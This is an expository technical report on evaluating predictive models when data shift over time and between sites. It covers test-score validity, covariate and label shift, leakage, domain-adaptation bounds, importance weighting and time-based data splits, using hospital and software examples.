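# Evaluating predictive models when data change over time and across projects

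## What a test score estimates and how data can change

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, such as a patient's symptoms or the text of a code change, to guess something not yet known, such as a diagnosis or a future bug. Developers fit the model to past records with known answers, then test it on records kept out of the fitting. The test score is reported in papers and on product pages, and it informs purchasing decisions. In use, the model is applied to later records, often from another organisation, and its performance on them can differ considerably from the test score. Researchers who study evaluation under changing data measure this difference, look for its causes and compare how well different tests predict it.

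A hypothetical city hospital has 12,000 emergency-department records, each with a chest X-ray, a list of symptoms and whether the patient had pneumonia. Its data team uses a random split, setting aside 2,000 records at random for testing, regardless of date or ward. The team's pneumonia model gets 93.5% of the test cases right. A year later, a network of outpatient clinics in another region starts using the model, although nobody has tested it on clinic patients. How much the clinics can infer from the 93.5% depends on what that number estimates.

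### What a held-out score estimates

Developers usually divide their records into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set to choose settings and thresholds, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version performs. The chosen version's validation score tends to overstate its performance, because a version can score best partly by luck. Consulting the test set repeatedly creates the same problem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the winning model's test error then underestimates its true error, sometimes substantially.

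A test score is an average. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of model f on one case with input x and true label y, for instance 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong. On n test cases the average loss, or empirical error, is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and it serves as an estimate of the expected error

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which is the average loss over endless further draws from the distribution that produced the test records. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions for reading R̂ as R. The test data must be independent of the model, the test records must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. The requirement of independent draws from one distribution is the i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"). Anyone who uses the score as a forecast extends the assumption to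 future records as well. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that no one can test it directly. It guides the collection of data, and it limits the population for which the estimate is valid.

When the conditions hold, R̂ differs from R only by chance, and the typical difference is proportional to 1/√n. For the hospital's 2,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.935 × 0.065 / 2000), or about 0.55 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 92.4% to 94.6%. With 20,000 test cases, the interval would extend only about a third of a point to either side. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) gives a more cautious bound, which requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1: with probability at least 1 − δ, R ≤ R̂ + √(log(1/δ)/2n). The margin in this bound shrinks at the same rate and is 2.7 points at n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05.

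Reported intervals are often too narrow even for the original distribution. With few records, developers tend to replace the single split with K-fold cross-validation, in which they cut the data into K parts and train K times, each time testing on the part left out. The K training sets overlap, so the K results are not independent, as Gorriz stresses. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect on 2,047 datasets and found that 95% intervals computed in the usual way had an actual coverage of 55%.

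For the clinics, though, the width of the interval hardly matters. Write P for the distribution of hospital cases and Q for that of clinic cases. The gap between the error that the clinics will experience and the error that the hospital measured splits into two terms:

R_Q − R̂ = (R_Q − R_P) + (R_P − R̂)

More hospital test data drives R_P − R̂ towards zero but does not change R_Q − R_P, which does not depend on n. A million hospital records would give the clinics a very precise estimate of the hospital's error rate, but not of their own. Any conclusion about R_Q requires either data from Q or an assumption about how Q differs from P.

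### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and that in deployment. Probability theory allows two ways of writing the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input; p(y) is how common each class is, and p(x|y) is how often each input occurs within a class. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors change.

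In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the clinics' patients are older than the hospital's, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms and a given X-ray is as likely to have pneumonia as before. The model can still do worse at the clinics simply because the mix of patients has changed. If it errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 11% of older ones, its error rate is 6.5% at the hospital, where a quarter of patients are older, and 9.5% at clinics where three quarters are.

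In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it may well look the same on an X-ray. Label shift also changes p(y|x). During an epidemic, for example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than in summer. This change follows from the new class frequencies by Bayes' rule, so anyone who knows the frequencies can correct for it.

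In concept drift, the relation between input and label changes in a way that new class frequencies do not account for. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) give the example of tax law in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. When the law changes, so do the taxpayer attributes that go with the label "compliant". The paper also gives a numerical example, in which a factory makes two products in equal numbers and 10% of each are defective. The factory then improves one product, whose defect rate falls to 5%. This changes the chance of a defect given the product. It also changes the make-up of the defects, since the improved product now supplies a third of them instead of half. Because both conditional distributions have changed, correcting an old model for either the product mix or the overall defect rate would not repair it.

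The literature uses "concept drift" in two senses. Webb and colleagues define it as any change in the joint distribution over time, as do the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and the more recent *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). *Frouros* (2022), which presents a drift-detection library, limits the term to a change in p(y|x) and notes that there has been little consensus. "Distribution shift" already covers the broad sense, so from here on "concept drift" means only a change in p(y|x).

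Covariate shift and label shift need different corrections, but data alone may not show which has occurred. Both alter the inputs, and only the inputs are available until the true labels arrive. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that the two cannot be distinguished from data in that setting without further assumptions. Knowledge of causes can help. Label shift is the natural assumption where the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift is the natural assumption where the inputs cause the label. Lipton and colleagues take this link from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). Webb and colleagues doubt that it applies widely, because in many real tasks some inputs influence the label, some result from it, and others only share a cause with it. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), critics have also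 found pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for common tasks. At the clinics, for example, patients may be older, pneumonia may be rarer and the X-ray machines may be of a different make, all at the same time.

### What a change in prevalence does to the metrics

How much a shift shows depends on the metric. For a classifier that flags cases as positive, these are the common ones:

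- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- AUC (also AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.
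- Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the cases to which a calibrated model gives 30%, about 30% turn out positive.

Suppose the hospital's model has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and pneumonia affects 10% of the hospital's patients but 1% of the clinics'. Suppose also that the change is pure label shift, so sick patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy patients. The counts per 10,000 patients are as follows.

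| | Hospital (10% positive) | Clinics (1% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.9% |

At the hospital nearly two flags in three are right. At the clinics six in seven are false alarms. The general formula, with π for the share of positives, is

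precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that the true positive rate, the false positive rate and AUC stay the same under such a shift. They don't change because they are calculated in a way that treats positives and negatives separately, so they don't depend on the proportion of each. A buyer who saw only an unchanged AUC would not know that staff at the clinics were about to follow up false alarms.

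Accuracy is no better as a guide, because it rises slightly. A rule that calls every patient healthy would be 99% accurate at the clinics, higher than the model. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore advise against comparing accuracy across samples with different prevalence.

The model's calibration also gets worse at the clinics, where pneumonia is less common. Suppose the model is calibrated at the hospital, where the odds of pneumonia start at 1 to 9. If it gives a patient a 50% chance of pneumonia, the patient's evidence has multiplied those odds by nine. At the clinics, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same evidence raises them to only 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. AUC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Flores and colleagues describe AUC as measuring an ideally calibrated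 version of the model, whatever probabilities the actual model gives. Calibration alone isn't enough either, since a forecast that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

### Leakage

Leakage makes the hospital's score wrong even for the hospital itself. Leakage is the use, in training or model selection, of information that would not be available when the model makes its real prediction. If the hospital's records list the antibiotics that doctors prescribed after diagnosing pneumonia, a model can infer the diagnosis from the prescription. It will score very well in the test, but it won't have this information for a new patient who has not yet been prescribed anything.

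Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sort leakage into eight types, including having duplicate records in the training and test sets, selecting input variables using the whole dataset, and using variables that are proxies for the outcome. Princeton's web page of the same title has a running list of known cases, which included 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of May 2024. The list doesn't show what share of papers are affected.

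Types of leakage differ greatly in how much they affect the measured AUC. Roth compared the AUC of clean and leaky versions of the same procedure on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the inputs using the test records, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds added 0.045, although the gain from seeds vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 records. These are averages over ordinary tables with no meaningful time order. Roth points out that random cross-validation cannot expose a mismatch in time, because shuffling destroys the time order needed to detect it.

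Kapoor and Narayanan also count a test set from the wrong distribution as leakage. This report treats that problem separately because it needs a different remedy. A team can remove the prescriptions from the hospital's data and get a valid score for the hospital, but the clinics' patients will still differ from the hospital's.

Leakage and shift are hardest to separate in dated records. *Validation beyond the random split*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, fits three simple regressions to monthly US retail sales from before 2020. One is a straight line through time. Its R², the share of variation that the model explains, is 0.93 on a random split but 0.45 when the model is trained on the years before 2013 and tested on those after. Under the random split, most test months have neighbouring months in the training data, so the model only has to fill gaps. A time-ordered split removes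 that help, just as holding out whole organisations removes the help a model gets from training on records from the same source.

### Level, ranking and outcome

The clinics could ask three questions about the hospital's test results: whether they will get the same scores, such as 93.5% accuracy or 0.64 precision; whether the model that scored best at the hospital is also the best choice for them; and whether a better score leads to a better outcome, such as fewer untreated patients. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Freiesleben and Zezulka make similar distinctions using terms from psychological testing. In their terms, a score or rank has external validity when it carries over to other data, and consequential validity when it reflects usefulness in an application.

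Models' scores can fall without changing their ranking. In the retail example, a model built on sales from the same month a year earlier comes first under both splits, the straight line second and a model built on recent months third, even though the scores of the last two drop by more than half. Rankings also held on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the main test of image recognition. When researchers collected a new test set by the original method in 2019, the models did 11 to 14% worse but kept their order. The cause is disputed. Roth takes the drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. The researchers' own explanation, as reported by Freiesleben and Zezulka, seems better. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in data collection, because newer models lost less and the effect of reuse should not shrink with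 time.

A change in prevalence can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the hospital has a second, more cautious model with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.02. At 10% prevalence, its F1 is 0.67, below the original model's 0.71. At 1%, its F1 is 0.34, above the original's 0.24, because false alarms now weigh more heavily. The models and their AUCs are unchanged. Rankings can also depend on the choice of metric when the data have not shifted. In Roth's experiments, that choice reversed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets.

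Outcomes depend on what people do with the predictions. In 2023 the neural network GraphCast became the first machine-learning model to beat an operational weather forecasting system on several key measures of WeatherBench, a standard test. Models of this kind often produce smooth, blurry forecasts as a hedge at longer horizons, and the usual metrics penalise a missed storm too little, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note. A grid operator who needs storm warnings may therefore benefit less from such a model than its scores suggest.

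Predictions can also change the events they predict. If clinicians treat every patient a sepsis model flags and the treatment works, many of those patients never develop sepsis, so the model's warnings count as errors. The Stanford chapter concludes that no passive test can detect such feedback, and that measuring it requires a randomised comparison in which some cases go without the model's predictions.

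## What theory guarantees when deployment data differ from training data

The model's error at the clinics is its error at the hospital plus R_Q − R_P, and hospital records alone are not enough to determine that difference. The clinics could measure it if they had labels, but true diagnoses take time to establish, so at first they have only inputs, which are their patients' X-rays and symptom lists. Theorists call this setting domain adaptation. The labelled records come from a source distribution P, here the hospital, and the unlabelled inputs come from a target distribution Q, here the clinics. The theory gives upper limits on the target error and identifies some things that no method can learn from such data.

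### A bound on the target error

The target error can exceed the source error by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. This follows because "the model is wrong" is an event. The bound is hard to use, however. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that the distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance also covers every event, including many that have no bearing on the model's errors.

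Their remedy is to count only differences that matter to the models under consideration. Let H be the class of models from which the developers choose, for instance all linear classifiers on the given inputs. Any two models h and h′ in H disagree on some set of inputs, and that set may be more common at the clinics than at the hospital. The divergence between the two input distributions is twice the largest such difference:

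D(P, Q) = 2 max |P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − Q(h(X) ≠ h′(X))|, over all h, h′ in H

For every model f in H, the bound is then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ D(P, Q) + λ, where λ = min [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)] over all h in H

The first term is the source error. The second depends only on inputs and is small when models in H can detect little difference between the patients in the two places. The third, λ, is the combined error of h\*, the best single model for both places. If the hospital and the clinics define pneumonia differently, no single model can be accurate in both, and λ is large.

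The proof compares f with h\* rather than directly with the truth. If f is wrong on a clinic patient, then either h\* is also wrong or f disagrees with h\*, so R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + Q(f ≠ h\*). By the definition of D, the rate at which the two models disagree is at most ½D higher at the clinics than at the hospital. At the hospital, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so P(f ≠ h\*) ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h\*'s error rates at the hospital and the clinics.

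A team can estimate the first two terms without target labels. The test score estimates R_P(f). To estimate the divergence, the team labels each hospital input 0 and each clinic input 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier errs on a share a of the hospital inputs and a share b of the clinic inputs, the estimate is 2(1 − a − b). This is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it makes no errors. Strictly, the estimate requires the best classifier in its class, which is computationally intractable to find for most classes. A weaker classifier makes the hospital and clinic inputs look more alike than they are.

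Estimating the third term, λ, requires target labels. Suppose the clinics' inputs had exactly the same distribution as the hospital's, but the clinics coded 8% of cases the opposite way. The classifier could not distinguish the two sets of inputs, so D would be zero. But every model would misclassify those cases at either the hospital or the clinics, so λ would be at least 8 points. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) compares bounds of this type, and most contain a similar term that nobody can estimate from source labels and target inputs alone.

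### How loose the bound is

Even with every term known, the bound can be far above the true error. In the earlier example of pure label shift, pneumonia affects 10% of hospital patients and 1% of clinic patients, and the model flags 12.5% of patients at the hospital and 5.75% at the clinics. If H includes the rule that everyone is healthy, the model and that rule disagree only on the flagged patients, so ½D is at least the difference between the two flag rates, 6.75 points. It is at most 9 points, because the share of sick patients changes by 9 points. The more cautious second model errs on 5.8% of hospital patients and 2.4% of clinic patients. If no model in H has a lower combined error, λ is the sum of these, 8.2 points. Adding ½D and λ to the source error of 6.5% gives a bound between 21% and 24%, whereas the model's true error at the clinics is 5.1%.

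A few labels would give a better guarantee. If the clinics established the diagnosis for 200 randomly chosen patients and found the model wrong on 5.1% of them, the previous section's cautious bound for a single test set would add 8.7 points. The clinics would then know with 95% confidence that the error is below 14%, without assuming anything about the hospital.

Estimating the divergence from samples widens the bound further. With m unlabelled records from each side, the theorem of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adds

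4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

δ is the permitted chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that models in H can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3. With d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 57 percentage points. The proof requires only half of this term, but 28 percentage points is still too much for most purposes.

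A richer class of models can increase the divergence. In an illustration by Redko and colleagues, a linear classifier fails to separate source points from target points, while a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the divergence is small for the linear class and large for the nonlinear class. A neural network could probably recognise the make of an X-ray machine from the image. If the clinics use another make, ½D is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative, even if the machine has no effect on the diagnosis. Developers can lower the divergence by training a network to discard whatever reveals the origin of a record. But Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that this can raise λ when the discarded information was also relevant to the label.

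*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) generalises the divergence to other losses, such as the absolute error of a predicted length of stay. Its discrepancy distance is the largest difference between source and target in the average loss of one model in H measured against another. For right-or-wrong classification, this distance equals ½D. The paper also replaces the VC dimension with a measure of how well H can fit random labels on the actual sample, which often gives a tighter estimate.

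Their bound on the target error also differs in form. It is the sum of the discrepancy, the target error of the target's best model, the source loss between f and the source's best model, and the source loss between the two best models. In an extreme case, H contains only one model, which errs on 15% of cases in both the source and the target, and the two input distributions are identical. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is then 15%, while the earlier bound is 45% because it includes the same error three times. Neither bound is always tighter, and the newer one still contains terms that require target labels.

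Both bounds are worst-case results. Measured losses are often much more regular, and across many models, accuracy on new data can rise almost linearly with accuracy on the old data (see "Whether model rankings survive a change of data").

### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can avoid depending on λ, by constructing two possible worlds that cannot be told apart without target labels.

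In a simplified version, the only input is a whole number from 0 to 1,999. Hospital patients have the odd numbers and are all healthy. Clinic patients have the even numbers and are all sick in world A but all healthy in world B. The models in H are thresholds, which classify everyone on one side of a cut-off as sick.

The hospital's records and the clinics' unlabelled inputs are the same in both worlds, so any method must produce the same model in both. For each clinic patient, that model's prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however many more records of the same kind are collected.

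The other conditions look favourable. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and the even numbers, so ½D is only 0.001. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both the training and the deployment data, so p(y|x) never conflicts between them. But λ is 0 in world B and almost 1 in world A. The adaptation bound is correct in both worlds, but nobody can know which value of λ to use.

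A second construction keeps λ small and makes the inputs differ. Zhao gives a short version. Suppose a model is trained at a hospital that treats no children and used at a clinic where 30% of patients are children. Two scenarios can have the same correct labels for every adult and opposite labels for every child. Each prediction for a child is then wrong in one of the two scenarios, so the model's errors on children total 30 percentage points across both and lower its accuracy at the clinic by at least 15 points in one of them.

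Together, the constructions show that a guarantee needs both a small divergence and a small λ. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition, and it is redundant when both hold. This matters because much work on adaptation assumes only covariate shift.

The same problem arises with real data, even if a disease that depends on whether a number is odd seems absurd. The paper argues that real inputs are so varied that the same one seldom occurs twice. No two X-rays are identical, so covariate shift alone is compatible with almost any labels at the clinics. Ruling out world A in practice requires a further assumption, such as that similar patients have similar diagnoses.

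Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong further assumptions, the number of records required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings they describe, most of those records can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually cheap to collect. Zhao describes another approach, in which the method must either return a model with low target error or reject the target sample as too different from the training data.

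### Importance weighting

Where covariate shift is credible and the hospital has seen every kind of clinic patient, its test records can yield an estimate of the clinics' error. The method is importance weighting. Each record gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

which is large for inputs that are more common at the clinics. The weighted average loss at the source then has the right expected value:

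E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)] = Σ p_source(x) · (p_target(x) / p_source(x)) · E[ℓ | x] = Σ p_target(x) · E[ℓ | x] = R_Q(f)

The last step uses covariate shift, since it takes the expected loss for a given input to be the same in both places.

In the earlier covariate shift example, a quarter of hospital patients and three quarters of clinic patients were 65 or older. The weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3 for an older patient and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for a younger one. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 test records cover 1,500 younger patients and 500 older ones, and the model makes 75 errors on the younger group and 55 on the older group. The unweighted error is 130/2,000, or 6.5%. The weighted error is (75 × 1/3 + 55 × 3)/2,000 = 190/2,000, or 9.5%, which is the clinics' true error.

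Weighting reduces precision because some records count more than others. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this loss, and here it is about 860 instead of 2,000. If only 1% of the hospital's patients were older, the test set would contain 20 of them, each with a weight of 75. The effective sample size would be about 36, and one additional error among those 20 patients would raise the estimate by 3.75 points. If the hospital had no older patients, their weight would be undefined because of division by zero, and there would be no records to reweight.

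The example also assumes that the team knows the weights. For images or long lists of symptoms, the team must estimate them, which Zhao describes as difficult in high dimensions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues add that weighting needs unrealistically large samples to reduce its variance.

Their main objection is that weighting can do harm that the data do not reveal. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The available models predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which is wrong on only 10% of the source and predicts 0 for every target case. Reweighted training uses only the records above 0.9, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and predicts 1 for every target case.

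If covariate shift holds, the target labels are all 1, and weighting reduces the error from 100% to 0%. But weighting raises the error from 0% to 100% if there has been concept drift and the target labels are all 0. In both cases the available data are the same and the reweighted model has a perfect weighted test score. Practical estimators that use unlabelled data are subject to the same ambiguity (see "Estimating error after deployment without labels").

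### How much history to use when data drift

Moving from the hospital to clinics changes the data all at once. Within one hospital, the data may instead change a little with every record, so that old records gradually become misleading. A team that wants a model for today's patients then has to choose r, the number of most recent records to train on.

Two errors pull in opposite directions. The first is statistical. For a class of VC dimension d, error rates measured on r records differ from the true average over that period by an amount of order √(d/r). The second comes from drift. Suppose no model's error rate changes by more than Δ from one record to the next. A record that is t steps old then comes from a distribution on which error rates differ from today's by at most tΔ. Every record in the window is less than r steps old, so the average over the window is off by at most rΔ. Ignoring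 constants, the total is

E(r) = √(d/r) + rΔ

Setting the derivative to zero gives −½ √d · r^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, and therefore

r = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 records.

| Window r | Statistical error √(d/r) | Drift error rΔ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

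With 10,000 records the sum exceeds 1. The bound is then useless, because no error rate can be off by more than 1, even though the statistical error is at its smallest. A hospital whose data drifted at this rate would get no guarantee from training on all its 12,000 records. At the best window the sum is 3(dΔ/4)^(1/3), so halving the sum requires drift eight times slower. Drift affects test sets in the same way. When testing a single finished model, d is replaced by roughly 1, and the best test window is about 290 records.

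The formula requires Δ, which a team rarely knows. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses the window without estimating Δ. It starts with the latest record and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling from r to 2r, it computes the error rate of each model in H on the latest r records and on the latest 2r, and finds the largest difference between the two for any model. If chance could explain that difference, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise, it stops and keeps r.

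For yes-or-no labels, the algorithm makes the comparison by training a model. It reverses the labels of the newer half of the 2r records and looks for the model that best fits all 2r. If nothing has changed, a model that fits the older half well must fit the reversed half badly. If a model fits both halves well, it matches the original labels of most older records but few newer ones, so the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. The cause may be concept drift, or the inputs that this model gets wrong may have become more common.

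Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of this guarantee in the worst case. If the data do not drift, the algorithm very probably keeps doubling its window until the next one would need more records than there are. It then uses more than half of the history, for example 8,192 of 12,000 records. The algorithm also benefits when changes cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, the labels of two small groups of inputs switch back and forth, so the distribution changes by Δ at every step but is never more than Δ away from today's. The algorithm can keep most of this history, which methods that assume steady drift would discard.

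However, the proof multiplies the statistical error by 21, which makes the sum in the worked example at least 1.4 for every window. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing there, even if the algorithm chooses well. The algorithm also needs exact solutions to training problems that are computationally hard for many classes, although approximate solutions give a weaker guarantee. The theorem also assumes that records are independent, which repeat visits by the same patient would violate.

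### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

Some methods attach the guarantee to individual predictions instead of the error rate. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. In its split form, the team sets aside calibration records with known labels and scores each one by how badly its true label fits the model. The team then finds the threshold below which, say, 90% of the scores fall, with a small correction for sample size. For a new patient, the set contains every label whose score is below the threshold, so an uncertain case may get both "pneumonia" and "healthy".

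The prediction set contains the true label with at least the chosen probability, here 90%, even if the model is poor. The proof assumes only that the records are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, including the new one, would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but drift violates it.

Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), worked out how much coverage is lost without it. Their method gives each calibration record i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and takes a weighted threshold. Let Z be the full sequence of records and Zⁱ the same sequence with record i and the new record swapped. The loss of coverage is then at most

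Σ wᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where d_TV is the total variation distance. If the records are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, and the loss is zero whatever the weights. If they are independent but drifting, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between record i and the new one. Low weights on the records that differ most therefore keep the loss small.

For a single change from P to Q, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between them. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating that distance is impractical without knowing the densities. In the label-shift example, the distance is known to be 9 points, so sets with 90% coverage at the hospital would cover at least 81% of clinic patients. Actual coverage could well be higher. For example, if the sets cover 92% of healthy patients and 72% of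 sick ones, overall coverage rises from 90% at the hospital to 91.8% at the clinics, where more patients are healthy.

Under gradual drift, equal weights bring back the problem of choosing a window length. If each step changes the distribution by at most Δ = 0.0001 in total variation, the bound on lost coverage for n equally weighted records is nΔ, which is 6.3 percentage points for 630 records and 100 points for 10,000. If each record instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the loss stays below 2 points however long the history is. But the threshold is then based on the equivalent of only about 200 equally weighted records, so it varies more from one calibration set to another.

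## How to split data by time and by project

A team with dated records from several sources can hold out the latest records, or all the records from some sources, and test the model on them. The result measures how the model would have done in one past deployment. It is a good forecast of the next deployment only if the two are similar.

Suppose a software company has 36 months of code changes from 20 projects, about 1,000 changes a month in total, and wants a model that flags changes likely to contain a bug. Bugs take time to surface, so the company labels a change clean only after three months without anyone tracing a bug to it. The right split depends on how the company will use the model.

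| Planned use | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Train once, use on later changes in the same projects | All projects, before one cutoff | All projects, after the cutoff |
| Retrain every month, same projects | All projects, before each cutoff | All projects, the month after each cutoff |
| Use on new projects, under conditions the data already cover | 16 projects, all months | The other 4 projects, all months |
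| Use on new projects at a later date | 16 projects, before each cutoff | The other 4 projects, after each cutoff |

### One cutoff or many

The first row describes a chronological holdout, which forecasters call a fixed-origin evaluation. It is easy to run, but Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that its result may reflect a peculiarity of the one test period, such as Christmas sales. A long test period also mixes easy and hard predictions, because a model usually does better one month after the cutoff than twelve months after it. The company should therefore report each month's score separately.

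Rolling-origin evaluation repeatedly moves the cutoff forward and tests again, so records tested in one round can join the training data in a later one. With an expanding window, each new model trains on the whole history, which is useful when that history is short. With a sliding window, the team drops the oldest records as it adds new ones, which suits data that drift. The test should also follow the team's planned retraining schedule. If the company intends to retrain only twice a year, a test with monthly retraining will use more recent training data than the model will have in practice.

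Measuring how much a model's performance decays over time requires a baseline. *Drift Happens* (2026) holds back 30% of the records from every period so that evaluators can compare a model's score on later periods with its score on unseen records from the periods it trained on. Without this baseline, a low score in month 30 could mean either that the model has become outdated or that the task was always hard.

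### The gap that label delay requires

At the start of month 25, the company does not yet have settled labels for all changes from months 22 to 24, so the model it builds that day can train only on changes through month 21. In general, a model built at the start of month c can train on changes through month c − 4.

| Built at the start of month | Expanding window | Sliding 12-month window | Labels not yet settled | Test month |
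|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1–21 | 10–21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| 26 | 1–22 | 11–22 | 23–25 | 26 |
| 30 | 1–26 | 15–26 | 27–29 | 30 |
| 36 | 1–32 | 21–32 | 33–35 | 36 |

Rolling forward month by month gives 12 test scores. The test labels arrive with the same delay, so the company cannot score month 36 until the end of month 39. If it runs the evaluation at the end of month 36, it can test only through month 33.

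Including the unsettled months would bias the training data, because many bugs in recent changes have not surfaced and those changes would look cleaner than they are. Incomplete records can also make failures look too common. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) predicted which jobs would fail in a 29-day record from a Google cluster. Failed jobs end sooner than successful ones, so among jobs that started on the last day, failures were more likely to have finished before the record ended. The study found a much higher failure rate on the last day and excluded that day's jobs.

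Even a strictly chronological split can train a model on outcomes that were not yet known at the time of prediction. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests loan-default models on each year from 2010 to 2018. In its retraining variant, the model for 2015 trains on loans issued from 2012 to 2014. A lender could not have built that model in January 2015, because it would not yet have known which of the December 2014 loans would default.

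The longer a label takes to observe, the older the latest usable training data will be. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the label is whether a person uses homelessness services within 12 months, so for a model built on 1 January 2019, the latest complete label period begins on 1 January 2018. The study also trains the model on earlier 12-month periods, starting every three months back to January 2013, and repeats this process for 18 build dates.

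The same rule applies to models that keep learning after deployment. A forecast made at time s for the next H steps can be fully checked only at s + H. *Training on the Future* (2026) lets a model learn from the complete outcome no earlier than s + H, and also simulates longer label delays. For comparison, it includes a leaky version that learns from values not yet observed. None of the four published methods it audits had been tested with different label delays.

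Some teams also leave a gap to keep closely related records apart. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking customers, puts three months between training and test data, and *Scalable Transit Delay Prediction at City Scale* (2026) puts a gap in each of its five rolling folds. If the gap is longer than the delay in actual use, the test is too pessimistic, because the deployed model would have fresher data.

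### What else must stop at the cutoff

The cutoff applies to everything the team estimates from data. The month-25 model needs its own averages for rescaling inputs, vocabulary for the text of code changes, selection of inputs and threshold for raising a flag. Hewamalage and colleagues warn in particular against smoothing, decomposing or normalising a whole series before splitting it, because the early values then contain information from the later ones.

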